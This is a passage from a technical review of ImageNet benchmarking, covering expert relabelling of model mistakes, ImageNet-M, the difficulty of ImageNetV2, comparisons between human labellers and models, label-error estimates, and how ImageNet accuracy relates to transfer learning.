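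The 97.9% is generous, partly because of how the test is scored. TensorFlow, a software library whose dataset catalogue includes these labels, recommends counting unclear answers as correct and leaving out "problematic" images, which include any whose original label the reviewers found wrong or unclear. A model therefore gets no credit for correctly identifying a feather boa that ImageNet labels a quill.

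The panel also let the validation images define each class, even when the images conflicted with the members' understanding of the word. This rule is sensible for a vague class, but it can lead to serious errors when most of a class is mislabelled. In the black-footed ferret class, 49 of the 50 photographs don't show the species, so applying the rule strictly would make "black-footed ferret" the right answer for a domestic ferret. This may be one reason why ViT-3B scores 97.8% on organisms, although Luccioni and Rolnick's experts rejected 12% of the labels on wild animals.

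### What kinds of mistake remain

The panel sorted the 378 remaining mistakes into four categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The model confuses two similar classes | A wall clock called a sundial | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | The object has no ImageNet class, so the model names a similar one | A chinchilla called a hamster | 14.3% |
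| Spurious correlation | The model names something the surroundings suggest but the picture doesn't show | A desk with a monitor and mouse called a desktop computer | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical | An unusual example of one class resembles another | A stove called a hamper | 7.9% |

The first two categories make up 78.3% of the mistakes. The chinchilla is an awkward case because the original label is "syringe", which is also in the picture. The model's prediction was roughly right about the animal, but the class list has no chinchilla class, so a correct prediction had to name something else in the picture.

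Vasudevan's team looked for pairs of classes that the model repeatedly confused, but most of the confused pairs occurred only once or twice. Cleaning up the training data for a few classes would therefore not remove many of the remaining mistakes.

The panel also rated each mistake as major or minor. A mistake was major if a person who understood the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Subtler errors were minor, such as confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog. About 40% of the mistakes were major. They covered 155 images, or 0.8% of the 20,000, so the model rarely made an obvious mistake on this test. However, Vasudevan's team acknowledge that the line between major and minor depends on the judgement of five people.

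The panel also reviewed a random 100 of the more than 900 unreviewed errors that ViT-3B made on ImageNetV2, the test set collected in 2019. It found that 47 were correct or had problematic labels, and it rated 41.5% of the other 53 as major mistakes. Both figures are close to those for the original validation images.

### The advantage of being reviewed

Vasudevan's team repeated the exercise with Greedy Soups, a model made by averaging the weights of several trained networks. Its top-1 accuracy was 90.9%, higher than ViT-3B's. On the labels corrected after the ViT-3B review, its multi-label accuracy was 98.1%, with 341 apparent mistakes. Of these, 198 were new answers. The panel found that 82 of the new answers were correct and another 10 were on problematic images, which left Greedy Soups with 249 mistakes and an accuracy of 98.6%.

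Before its own review, Greedy Soups led ViT-3B by 0.2 points. Afterwards it led by 0.7, although neither model had changed. If a model gives *u* answers that no one has judged, and reviewers would strike a share *a* of them from its list of mistakes, its accuracy on *N* images is too low by about

$$\frac{u \, a}{N}$$

Greedy Soups had 198 unjudged answers, and reviewers accepted 46.5% of them, which added about 0.5 points to its score ($198 \times 0.465 / 20{,}000$). ViT-3B had 221, and reviewers accepted 63%, so the first part of its review alone added about 0.7 points. These amounts are small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but large compared with the gaps between leading models. A newly released model is at a disadvantage against any model whose mistakes experts have already reviewed, and the disadvantage grows the more its answers differ from those of earlier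 models.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck 2,972 disputed images and showed them GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on those images was 34% against the first labels and 55% against the revised ones. This raised its accuracy over all 31,250 images in the study by about two percentage points. Some of this gain is deserved, but models whose answers were not shown to the annotators did not have the same chance to get them added to the labels.

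A review of mistakes also misses any error that a model shares with the original label, because the answer counts as correct and never reaches the panel. Vasudevan's team say they never reviewed images on which every model they evaluated repeated a wrong label. Shankar's reviewers had caught some of these errors when they judged earlier models' answers, but the panel did not recheck those judgments. The panel overturned at least 77 of the 455 answers that Shankar's team had marked wrong, and it would probably have overturned some of those marked right too. Because it checked only the answers marked wrong, its review could do little except raise the score.

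The blind spot could be large. Volkov and colleagues also re-annotated the images that models got "right". Their results imply that EVA-02, whose top-1 accuracy is similar to ViT-3B's, predicted the original label on at least 1,370 validation images where the annotators had rejected it. If these were spread evenly, about 550 would fall among the 20,000 images, more than the 378 ViT-3B predictions that the panel still counted as mistakes. The comparison is rough because Shankar's team had already excluded some of these images and some of the rejections in ReImageNet are probably wrong.

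### ImageNet-M

To deal with unreviewed answers, Vasudevan's team proposed using a test set small enough to label exhaustively and continuing to update its labels. They built this set, ImageNet-M (short for ImageNet-Major), from the 155 images on which ViT-3B had made a major mistake. They ran three more models on those images: a model pretrained on Instagram photographs, a version of the vision-language model CoCa that hadn't trained on ImageNet's labels, and Greedy Soups. They kept the 68 images on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake, and tried to add every valid label, including ones that no model had yet predicted.

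Of the 68 images, 36 involve fine-grained mistakes, 15 spurious correlations, 12 objects outside the class list, and 5 non-prototypical examples. The team considered a perfect score achievable because people who know the classes would find all of these mistakes obvious.

| Model | Correct out of 68 | Used to choose the images? |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 0 | Yes |
| Instagram-pretrained model | 9 | Yes |
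| Greedy Soups | 19 | Yes |
| CoCa, without ImageNet training | 24 | Yes |
| Most models from AlexNet to ResNets | 10–25 | No |
| CoCa, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 42 | No |

AlexNet scores in the same range as Greedy Soups, though its top-1 accuracy is more than 30 points lower. This is mostly because of how the team chose the images. ViT-3B scores zero by construction, and the other three models also score low because the team kept images that those models got wrong. An older model that makes different mistakes will get some of these images right even if it is much worse overall. The difference between the two versions of CoCa also doesn't show how much fine-tuning helps, because the team used only one of them to choose the images.

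The fine-tuned CoCa's 42 is more encouraging, because it is well above what the older models achieved on the same terms. With only 68 images, though, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Vasudevan's team advise against using ImageNet-M purely as a score, and suggest researchers read through their model's mistakes instead. In their example, a model that gets 40 images right and makes only minor mistakes on the rest could be better for some uses than one that gets 55 right but makes only major mistakes.

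ImageNet-M seems to have had little use since. Scores for models released after 2022 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether current models have solved it. The team did begin the updates it had promised. It reviewed the mistakes of four newer models, found five new answers, accepted one and added it to the labels. But TensorFlow still lists the version that introduced ImageNet-M as its newest. Anyone who uses that version to test a 2026 model on the 20,000 images is probably comparing unreviewed answers with reviewed ones.

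Volkov and colleagues also favour continued correction, but of the whole validation set. They argue that researchers should stop treating the labelling of a benchmark as a one-time task, and their online preview tool lets anyone suggest a correction. This approach covers the images that a review of mistakes leaves out, but checking 50,000 images is far more work than checking a few hundred.

### Sorting mistakes automatically

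A panel can't review hundreds of models, so Peychev and colleagues wrote a program that sorts mistakes into nearly the same categories. They ran it on 962 models. For each answer that differs from the original label, the program asks a series of questions and stops at the first "yes":

1. Does the predicted class mean the same as the label, or include it? "Tusker" is acceptable for an African elephant, but not the other way round.
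2. Is the answer a valid label for something else in the picture? The program uses Shankar's labels with the panel's corrections.
3. Does the answer belong to the same group of similar classes as a valid label? The team defined 161 groups of classes that an untrained person might confuse, such as the cornet and the French horn.
4. Does the picture show something similar that isn't on the class list? The program finds the ten most similar training images and checks whether any belongs to the same group as the model's answer. If so, it uses CLIP to choose the best name for the object from a longer list. If that name isn't an ImageNet class, the answer is "yes".
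5. Did the panel mark the image as a non-prototypical example?
6. Does the predicted class often appear alongside a valid label? One model answered "ski" for a photograph of a ski mask and mountains with no skis in it. The program has a list of 1,019 such pairs, taken from the ReaL labels.

The first two steps remove answers that aren't really mistakes. Peychev's team call the next two kinds of mistake minor and the last two explainable. Any mistake that remains is a "model failure", the most severe category. The program checks the mildest explanations first, so when several apply, it chooses the mildest one.

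Peychev's team found that as models become more accurate, a smaller share of their mistakes are model failures, the severe kind. Model failures therefore fall faster than total mistakes. For example, if a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and the share of model failures falls from 40% to 20%, model failures fall from 4% of images to 1%. For man-made objects, this share drops about three times as fast once top-1 accuracy passes roughly 80%. For the best models, the program can explain up to 95% of all top-1 errors. Peychev's team conclude that top-1 accuracy understates how good models are but is still a useful measure of progress.

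The program's agreement with the panel is weaker than it first appears. These are its results for ViT-3B's 378 mistakes:

| Panel's category | Mistakes | Program agrees | Program finds no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 25 |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | 54 | 20 | 14 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 | 23 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 378 | 231 | 62 |

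The program couldn't explain 62 of the mistakes. On the other 316, it agrees with the panel 231 times (73%), but a program that always answered "fine-grained" would agree 217 times (69%). For Greedy Soups, the program agrees on 163 of 220 mistakes and always answering "fine-grained" would agree on 161, so the program barely does better. It is especially poor at identifying spurious correlations. Peychev's team inspected the 85 disagreements on ViT-3B and thought the panel was clearly right in only 32, though they were judging their own program.

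The program's definition of a severe mistake also differs from the panel's. The program treats every fine-grained mistake as minor, but the panel rated many of them major, including the 36 in ImageNet-M. The program also treats a mistake as explainable if the model named an absent object that often appears in similar scenes. A person might find that mistake as bad as any other. A falling share of model failures therefore doesn't necessarily mean a falling share of mistakes that people would find obvious.

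The panel's own ratings show a small difference in the same direction. Major mistakes made up 40.7% of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes and 35.7% of Greedy Soups' 249, a difference that could easily be chance. Vasudevan's team found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major mistakes first. But with so few mistakes, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of more than about eight points, so it doesn't contradict the trend across 962 models.

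Some of that trend could come from the program's labels, which the panel had corrected using answers from two of the strongest models of 2022. Similar models benefit from those corrections, while a correct answer from a very different model could count as a failure if it isn't among the labels. This is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because weak models make thousands of mistakes and Beyer's raters also found that clear mistakes became rarer as accuracy rose. However, most of the 962 models come from public collections of trained ImageNet classifiers, so the trend is weak evidence of how supervised models compare with multimodal language models.

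## New test images and trained human labellers

All the evidence so far comes from the same 50,000 photographs. Relabelling them can show that a model's answer was right, but not how well the model would do on photographs that researchers haven't spent years testing on, or how well a careful person would do on the same test. A group based mainly at Berkeley investigated both questions, first by collecting new photographs and then by having five people take the test.

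### Repeating the search and the vote

Researchers often choose a network's design and training settings by checking which version scores best on the validation set. This can fit a model to those particular images even though it never trains on them. Recht and colleagues wanted to know how much of the progress on ImageNet came from such fitting, so they built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure used to create ImageNet.

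The team searched Flickr with the same kinds of query used for ImageNet and limited the results to photographs uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each candidate, viewing the images in grids of 48 with instructions based on the original ones. Each grid also included a few validation images, so the team could measure selection frequency (the share of workers who say a class is present) for old and new photographs together.

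They then matched the selection frequencies of the two sets class by class. If 40% of the goldfish validation images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that band. Finally, they checked the new images by hand and removed incorrect ones, which left 10,000 images, ten per class.

Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed:

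| Model | Original top-1 | ImageNetV2 top-1 | Rank (original → new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 → 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

Let $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ be a model's accuracy on the two test sets, and $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ its accuracy on the unlimited pools of photographs from which the two sets are samples. The drop has three parts:

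$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}) + (P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}}) + (P_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}})$$

The first part is the effect of fitting the old test images, the second is a difference between the pools, and the third is random sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images.

If fitting were the main cause, later models should lose more than earlier ones, because researchers had more chances to tune them. Instead, new accuracy follows a line with a slope above 1:

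$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,A_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test corresponds to 1.11 points on the new one. Recht's team therefore attributed the drop in accuracy to a difference between the two sets of images, though they note that fitting to the old test could still have inflated every model's old score by about the same amount.

This is good evidence that top-1 accuracy ranks these models correctly on new photographs. It is much weaker evidence about labelling bias, because the new labels came from the same kind of search and vote. A model that learned such a bias from the training images can also gain accuracy from it on ImageNetV2.

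The size of the drop depends heavily on which photographs the collectors accept. Recht's team made two more test sets from the same candidate images, one with images that at least 70% of workers had selected and one with the ten images that workers had selected most often in each class.

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
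| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The results span 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and some small networks designed to match it. An accuracy of 80% therefore means little unless the reader knows how clear the photographs are.

A simple model shows how scores can move this much without changing the ranking. Give each classifier a skill *s*, and let the difficulty of the images follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and a classifier gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, its accuracy is

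$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Harder images raise $\mu$ and lower every score, but the more skilful classifier stays ahead. A shift that lowers one model's score from 83% to 72% lowers another's from 78% to 66%, close to ResNet-152's drop. The gap grows from five points to about six, so a slope above 1 doesn't require better models to be especially resistant to new images.

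### Why matching left the new images harder

ImageNetV2 is harder than the original validation set even though workers had selected its images slightly more often, 73% of the time against 71%. Engstrom and colleagues traced this discrepancy to the small number of votes per image.

They explain it with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that "match" the first pile. About one fair coin in a thousand lands heads ten times, so a large enough pile contains many matches. The two groups look identical on these ten flips, but when flipped again, the selected fair coins land heads only half the time.

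Most Flickr candidates are less clear than the validation images, which had already passed ImageNet's vote. When eight of ten workers select a Flickr photograph, it is fairly likely to be a mediocre one that got more votes than it usually would, while a validation image with eight votes is more likely to be a good one that got fewer. Matching the two sets on votes therefore pairs clearer old photographs with less clear new ones, even though no worker is biased.

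Engstrom's team worked this out for a simplified case. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the distribution of true selection frequencies among validation images, meaning the frequencies that an unlimited number of workers would give, and $p_{\text{Flickr}}$ the distribution among candidates. With *n* votes per image, the matched set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+c}\,p_{\text{old}} + \frac{c}{n+c}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

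where *c* is larger when the candidates' true frequencies vary less. In the team's illustration *c* is 4, so with ten votes the matched set is 71% what the collectors wanted and 29% unfiltered Flickr. More votes shrink the second part but never remove it.

To test this on the real data, they put validation and ImageNetV2 images in the same grids and collected 40 votes on each image. Workers selected the validation images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time, so ImageNetV2, which had been two points ahead, was now 4.5 points behind. Both figures rose, probably because workers were screened more strictly.

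The bias also appears in Recht's own votes. When Engstrom's team matched images using only five votes each, the average drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. When they matched images on some of the votes and checked the result against the rest, the votes used for matching overstated the chosen images' true selection frequency by two to three points.

They then estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images were as clear as the validation images, by giving more weight to clearer ones. The estimate depends on how they treat the remaining noise in the 40 votes:

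| Method | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 points |
| Reweight using the 40 votes as they stand | 5.7 points |
| Also estimate the leftover bias by leaving out one vote at a time | 4.6 points |
| Fit a statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The last method attributes 8.1 of the 11.7 points to less clear photographs. It relies on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but all the methods support the same conclusion, and the second needs few assumptions. The remaining drop could shrink further because some workers tick more boxes than others. Two groups of workers, years apart, have also approved the old images, but only one group has approved the new ones.

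After the last adjustment, the slope between old and new accuracy is 1.01 ± 0.09, down from Engstrom's unadjusted figure of 1.13. This weakens the argument that better models gain even more on new images, but there is still no sign that later models improved by fitting the old images.

### Crowded photographs as an explanation

Less clear images aren't the only candidate. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that ImageNetV2 has more photographs with several valid labels, on which top-1 accuracy penalises correct answers. They put the share at about 48%, compared with 16% of the validation images that have ReaL labels. With 315 models, they compared the drop under two measures:

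| Measure | Drop from the validation set to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 6 to 14 points |
| Multi-label accuracy | 0 to 11 points |

Under the second measure, 78 of the models lose less than one point.

The weakness is that the two sets of labels came from different procedures. ReaL automatically kept a single label on half of its images. For ImageNetV2, annotators chose from EVA-02's top 20 predictions for every image, according to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, an earlier paper from the same group. Two people labelled each image, and five of the more experienced annotators rechecked the 6,425 images where the two had disagreed or left out the original label. This procedure will find more second objects than ReaL's, which will raise multi-label accuracy on ImageNetV2 relative to the validation set. ReImageNet's more thorough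 annotators found several labels on 33% of the validation images, twice ReaL's share.

Shankar's team applied the same procedure to 1,000 images from each set and found multiple labels on 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones. Anzaku and colleagues quote these figures themselves. If a model matches the recorded label half as often on images with multiple labels as on images with one, the increase of 4.4 percentage points would lower its accuracy by about two points. That matters, but it is much less than the difference between 16% and 48% implies.

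Anzaku's team also propose a stricter measure, which takes as many guesses from a model as the image has labels. It groups images by their number of labels and gives each group equal weight in the average. On this measure, the drop shrinks to between 0 and 6 points. That figure isn't comparable with the other drops, because the 237 new images with five labels count as much as the 5,083 with one. The published formula also can't be exactly the one they used. It gives credit for every class that a model rightly leaves out, so a model that got all nine labels wrong on an image would still score 98%, yet they report scores of around 70% on a test whose images have up to nine labels.

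Their results don't support their conclusion that models do at least as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original images. Many models still lose several points under multi-label accuracy. When it has to find every label, the typical model also usually does worse on ImageNetV2 images than on original images with the same number of labels.

### Five people take the test

If ImageNetV2 were harder only because of faulty labels or unrecognisable photographs, people should lose accuracy on it too. Shankar and colleagues tested this by labelling the images themselves. Three of the five labellers had earlier judged the models' guesses on these images, so they stayed away from the data for six months. The other two, D and E, had never seen the test images.

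All five labellers trained on 3,000 validation images that were not in the test. They did extra drills on groups they found hard, such as terriers, monkeys and marmots, with immediate feedback on each answer. During the test they could search the class list, consult their labelling guide and look at 100 training images of any class. They labelled 1,000 validation images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together, over 28 days. The median time was 26 seconds per image, but some images took up to 40 minutes.

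In the label review that followed, the participants couldn't look up their own answers and saw models' guesses mixed in with people's. The scores are multi-label accuracies:

| Test-taker | All classes, original | All classes, ImageNetV2 | Objects, original | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
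| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

FixRes, the best model in the comparison, was pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs. It scored 5.9 points lower on the new images, and the drop across all the models ranged from 5 to 8 points. Each human labeller's overall score changed by less than one point.

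Person C scored over 99% on objects in both sets, so at most about 1% of those images had labels that a knowledgeable person couldn't match. FixRes made mistakes on 5% of the old object images and 11% of the new ones, so bad labels can explain only a minority of its mistakes.

The hardest images support the same conclusion. All five people failed on ten of the 2,000 images (nine of dogs and one of a monkey), and all 72 models from the team's earlier study failed on 27, mostly of objects. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups. People and models should all fail on an image with a hopeless label, so the sample can't contain many such images.

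These limits apply to the corrected labels. The test doesn't show that people would match the original labels 99% of the time, and on crowded photographs they almost certainly wouldn't. The people taking the test also helped decide which answers were right, so their scores may be somewhat too high. Someone who believes an object is a goblet will probably believe it again when reviewing the labels.

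FixRes may also have been marked wrong for some correct answers, because it is newer than the 72 models whose guesses the team had judged. Vasudevan and colleagues concluded that 44% of ViT-3B's apparent errors on the original images, and 47% of a sample from ImageNetV2, were not errors. The same correction would cut FixRes's error rate from 4.5% to about 2.5% on the original images and from 10.4% to about 5.5% on ImageNetV2, so its accuracy would still be three points lower on ImageNetV2. That correction is probably too large, because the labels on these 2,000 images had already had an extra review.

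ImageNetV2 has three versions of very different difficulty, and Shankar's paper doesn't say which one the 1,000 test images came from. Subtracting the 5 to 8 points from the earlier 11 to 14 therefore doesn't show how much multi-label scoring explains. The comparison between people and models is still valid because both labelled the same photographs.

Shankar's result fits with Engstrom's. Untrained workers accept ImageNetV2's labels less often, which suggests that its photographs are less typical or less clear, although people who know the classes can still name what is in them. The matching bias explains why the new set is harder than its makers intended, but the models' lower accuracy on it is still a shortcoming.

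### The people fall behind, except on objects

Two years later, Vasudevan's team rescored the best person, E, on the 1,000 original images using the labels from their expert review, and added two newer models:

| Test-taker | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Person E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Greedy Soups beats the best person by 12 images overall, entirely because of images of animals and other organisms. On objects, the person leads by 0.2 points, or about one photograph, which is effectively a tie. Person C had done slightly better than E on objects in the first scoring, but Vasudevan's team chose E because E had the best overall score.

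The new labels probably favour the models a little, because the review started from the models' mistakes rather than the person's. Even so, models had clearly caught up with trained people on these images by 2022. Vasudevan's team did not repeat the human comparison on ImageNetV2, where people's advantage had been larger.

### Label errors in other test sets

ImageNetV2 is one of several test sets that use ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a model misclassified them. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. Volkov and colleagues used ReImageNet to estimate how many labels in these sets are wrong.

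They ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g on each set and kept the images on which both gave the same answer. On the original validation images, ReImageNet's labels contradict 4.7% of these shared answers, which the team treats as the models' normal rate of joint error. (For test sets with fewer classes, they calculate this rate from those classes alone.) If the labels of another test set contradict the shared answers more often, they blame the excess on wrong labels:

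$$\text{estimated wrong labels} = (\text{contradiction rate} - \text{normal rate}) \times \text{images with a shared answer}$$

| Test set | Images with a shared answer | Contradiction rate | Normal rate | Estimated wrong labels | Share of contradictions blamed on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 of 10,000 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 | 57% |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 of 7,500 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 | 83% |
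| ImageNet-R | 22,622 of 30,000 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 | 40% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 of 50,889 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2,861 | 65% |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 of 18,574 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 | 41% |

Volkov's team call these figures lower bounds because the method can't detect a wrong label that both models repeat, or one on an image where they disagree. But the figures are lower bounds only if the models' shared answers are wrong equally often on every test set, which is probably not the case. Suppose two models are both right on 700 of 1,000 easy images and share a wrong answer on 35. The normal error rate for their shared answers is then 35 out of 735, or 4.8%. On 1,000 harder images, they are both right on 500 and share a wrong answer on 60, an error rate of 10.7%. The method would count the excess over 4.8% as wrong labels, and so report 33 of them even if every label were correct.

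The team chose GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g because earlier work had suggested that their errors were uncorrelated, but Volkov's own figures make that doubtful. GPT-5.4 is wrong on 22.4% of the original images and SigLIP2-g on 11.0%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2.5%. Both are actually wrong on 4.7%, so they evidently tend to fail on the same images, and harder test sets contain more such images. If they give the same answer on about 68% of the images they both get wrong, as they do on ImageNetV2, they share a wrong answer on about 3.2% of the original images.

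ReImageNet also includes 410 images with one valid label whose object is a toy, drawing or other rendition. GPT-5.4's accuracy is 2.3 points lower on these than on all single-label images, and SigLIP2-g's is 3.8 points lower. Their joint error rate on renditions would therefore be a fairer baseline for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than their rate on ordinary photographs.

The ImageNetV2 comparison has a second problem, because it uses two kinds of label. An answer shared by both models counts as correct on the original images if it matches any of ReImageNet's labels, but on ImageNetV2 it has to match the single recorded label. If both models predict "monitor" for a photograph labelled "desk" that shows both, the method counts the label as wrong when it is only incomplete. This could account for much of the excess. In the 625-class study by Kisel and colleagues, SigLIP2-g lost credit for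 valid answers on 7.5% of the original images, which is more than the 6.4-point excess on ImageNetV2. Scoring the shared answers on the original images against the original labels would have been a better control.

Vasudevan's panel provides a rough outside check on ImageNetV2. It struck out 47% of the errors there, which is not far from the 57% of contradictions that Volkov's method attributes to labels. So 436 may be a reasonable estimate of how many shared answers are unfairly marked wrong on ImageNetV2, though not of how many labels are false. The panel didn't review the other sets. The 83% for ImageNet-A is the least believable figure in the table, because its makers chose photographs that are hard for models.

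## Whether ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on other tasks

Models mostly kept their order on ImageNetV2, but that test uses the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, and few people need to sort photographs into those classes. More often, people adapt a network trained on ImageNet to their own task, such as spotting diseased leaves. Researchers call this transfer. If top-1 accuracy measures something useful, networks that score higher on ImageNet should also do better after being adapted.

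The way to adapt a network with the least computation is to leave it unchanged and train a simple new classifier on its features, the numbers that its last internal layer produces for each photograph. Fine-tuning takes more computation because it continues to train the whole network on the new images.

### Twelve datasets from the web

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 networks with ImageNet top-1 accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They tested each network on 12 other datasets, including pets, food, aircraft and textures, and averaged its results. They then calculated the correlation *r* between this average and ImageNet accuracy. An *r* of 1 means the average rises in a straight line with ImageNet accuracy, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

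If both scores follow bell curves, the network with the higher ImageNet accuracy in a random pair is also better on the other tasks with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| How the network is used | Correlation | Chance that the better ImageNet network is better elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with a simple new classifier | 0.99 | 95% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 91% |
| Same design, trained from scratch on the new task | 0.55 | 69% |

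These figures are for the average of 12 tasks, and performance on any single task is harder to predict. For networks trained from scratch, the correlation also depended on dataset size. It was 0.86 for the five larger datasets but only 0.29 for the seven with fewer than 10,000 images.

Training on ImageNet first hardly helped on two datasets, one of cars and one of aircraft. Inception v4 reached 93.3% on 196 car models after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch. On aircraft, it reached 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has only about ten broad classes of car, so a network trained on it learns little about telling car models apart. Better network designs still scored higher on both datasets.

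The correlation of 0.99 also depended on training every network the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used features from publicly released versions of the networks, the correlation fell to 0.37, which could be due to chance. They traced the difference to four training settings, including label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in each label. The settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but affected transfer by about as much as the difference between the best and worst networks.

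For example, the public version of NASNet-A Large scored 82.7% on ImageNet. The version retrained without these settings scored 80.8% but had better features for other tasks, so a gain of a point or two on ImageNet can come with worse features. Among the public networks, a ResNet-152 with a top-1 accuracy of only 76.8% had the best features. The settings mattered much less with fine-tuning.

### Six datasets from practical work

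All 12 of those datasets came mostly from the web, as ImageNet did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, chose six datasets that specialists had collected for a practical purpose, and fine-tuned 19 networks on each. The networks ranged from AlexNet, at 56.5% on ImageNet, to EfficientNet-B4, at 83.4%. The correlations for all 19 in this table follow from their published scores:

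| Task | Correlation, all 19 networks | Correlation, the 14 above 70% | Gain per ImageNet point, the 14 above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins under a microscope | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Skin cancer | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

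The correlations no longer look strong when the five weakest networks are removed. On the camera-trap photographs, about 88% of the covariance between the two scores comes from the difference between those five networks and the other 14. Such a correlation shows that AlexNet is worse than a modern network, which was already known, but is little help in choosing among modern ones.

Some of the drop is automatic, though. Suppose performance on a task rises by *b* points for each ImageNet point, with random scatter of standard deviation $\sigma$ around that line. If the networks' ImageNet accuracies have standard deviation *s*, the correlation is

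$$r = \frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2 s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

With a slope of $b = 1$ and scatter around the line of $\sigma = 2$ points, the correlation is 0.97 when the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy, $s$, is 8 points, but 0.45 when $s$ is 1 point, even though the relationship is the same. For the camera traps, the narrower range of ImageNet accuracy alone would lower the correlation from 0.79 to about 0.5. The observed correlation is lower still, at 0.17, but with only 14 networks the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. The slope is a better guide than the correlation, and it is close to zero for four of the six tasks.

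A narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because Kornblith's networks spanned only nine points of ImageNet accuracy and still gave correlations above 0.95. The difference may be partly because Kornblith's team trained their networks identically and averaged over many tasks. But Fang and colleagues also found a strong correlation when they used their own method on CIFAR-10, one of the earlier web datasets, so the choice of tasks seems to matter.

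They suspect that gains on ImageNet carry over mainly to other images from the web. The evidence for this is mixed. By their own measure of visual similarity, the protein images are the least like ImageNet, yet accuracy on them rises most steeply with ImageNet accuracy. The satellite result is weak evidence either way, because most of the networks were already above 99% and had almost no room to improve.

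Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did no better on diabetic eye disease, although higher scores were possible. More training data, larger images and more varied alterations of the training photographs raised ResNet-50's score on the competition's hidden test by at least 0.03, to 0.896. With the same changes, the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. The winning entry, which combined several networks, scored 0.936.

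One result in the same paper is more favourable to ImageNet accuracy as a predictor. The largest CLIP model, which Fang's team list at 85.4% on ImageNet, beat all 19 networks on all six tasks after fine-tuning, by almost five points on the camera traps. But it also uses larger images and trained on a far bigger and more varied collection, and these advantages may explain both its ImageNet score and its results on the six tasks.

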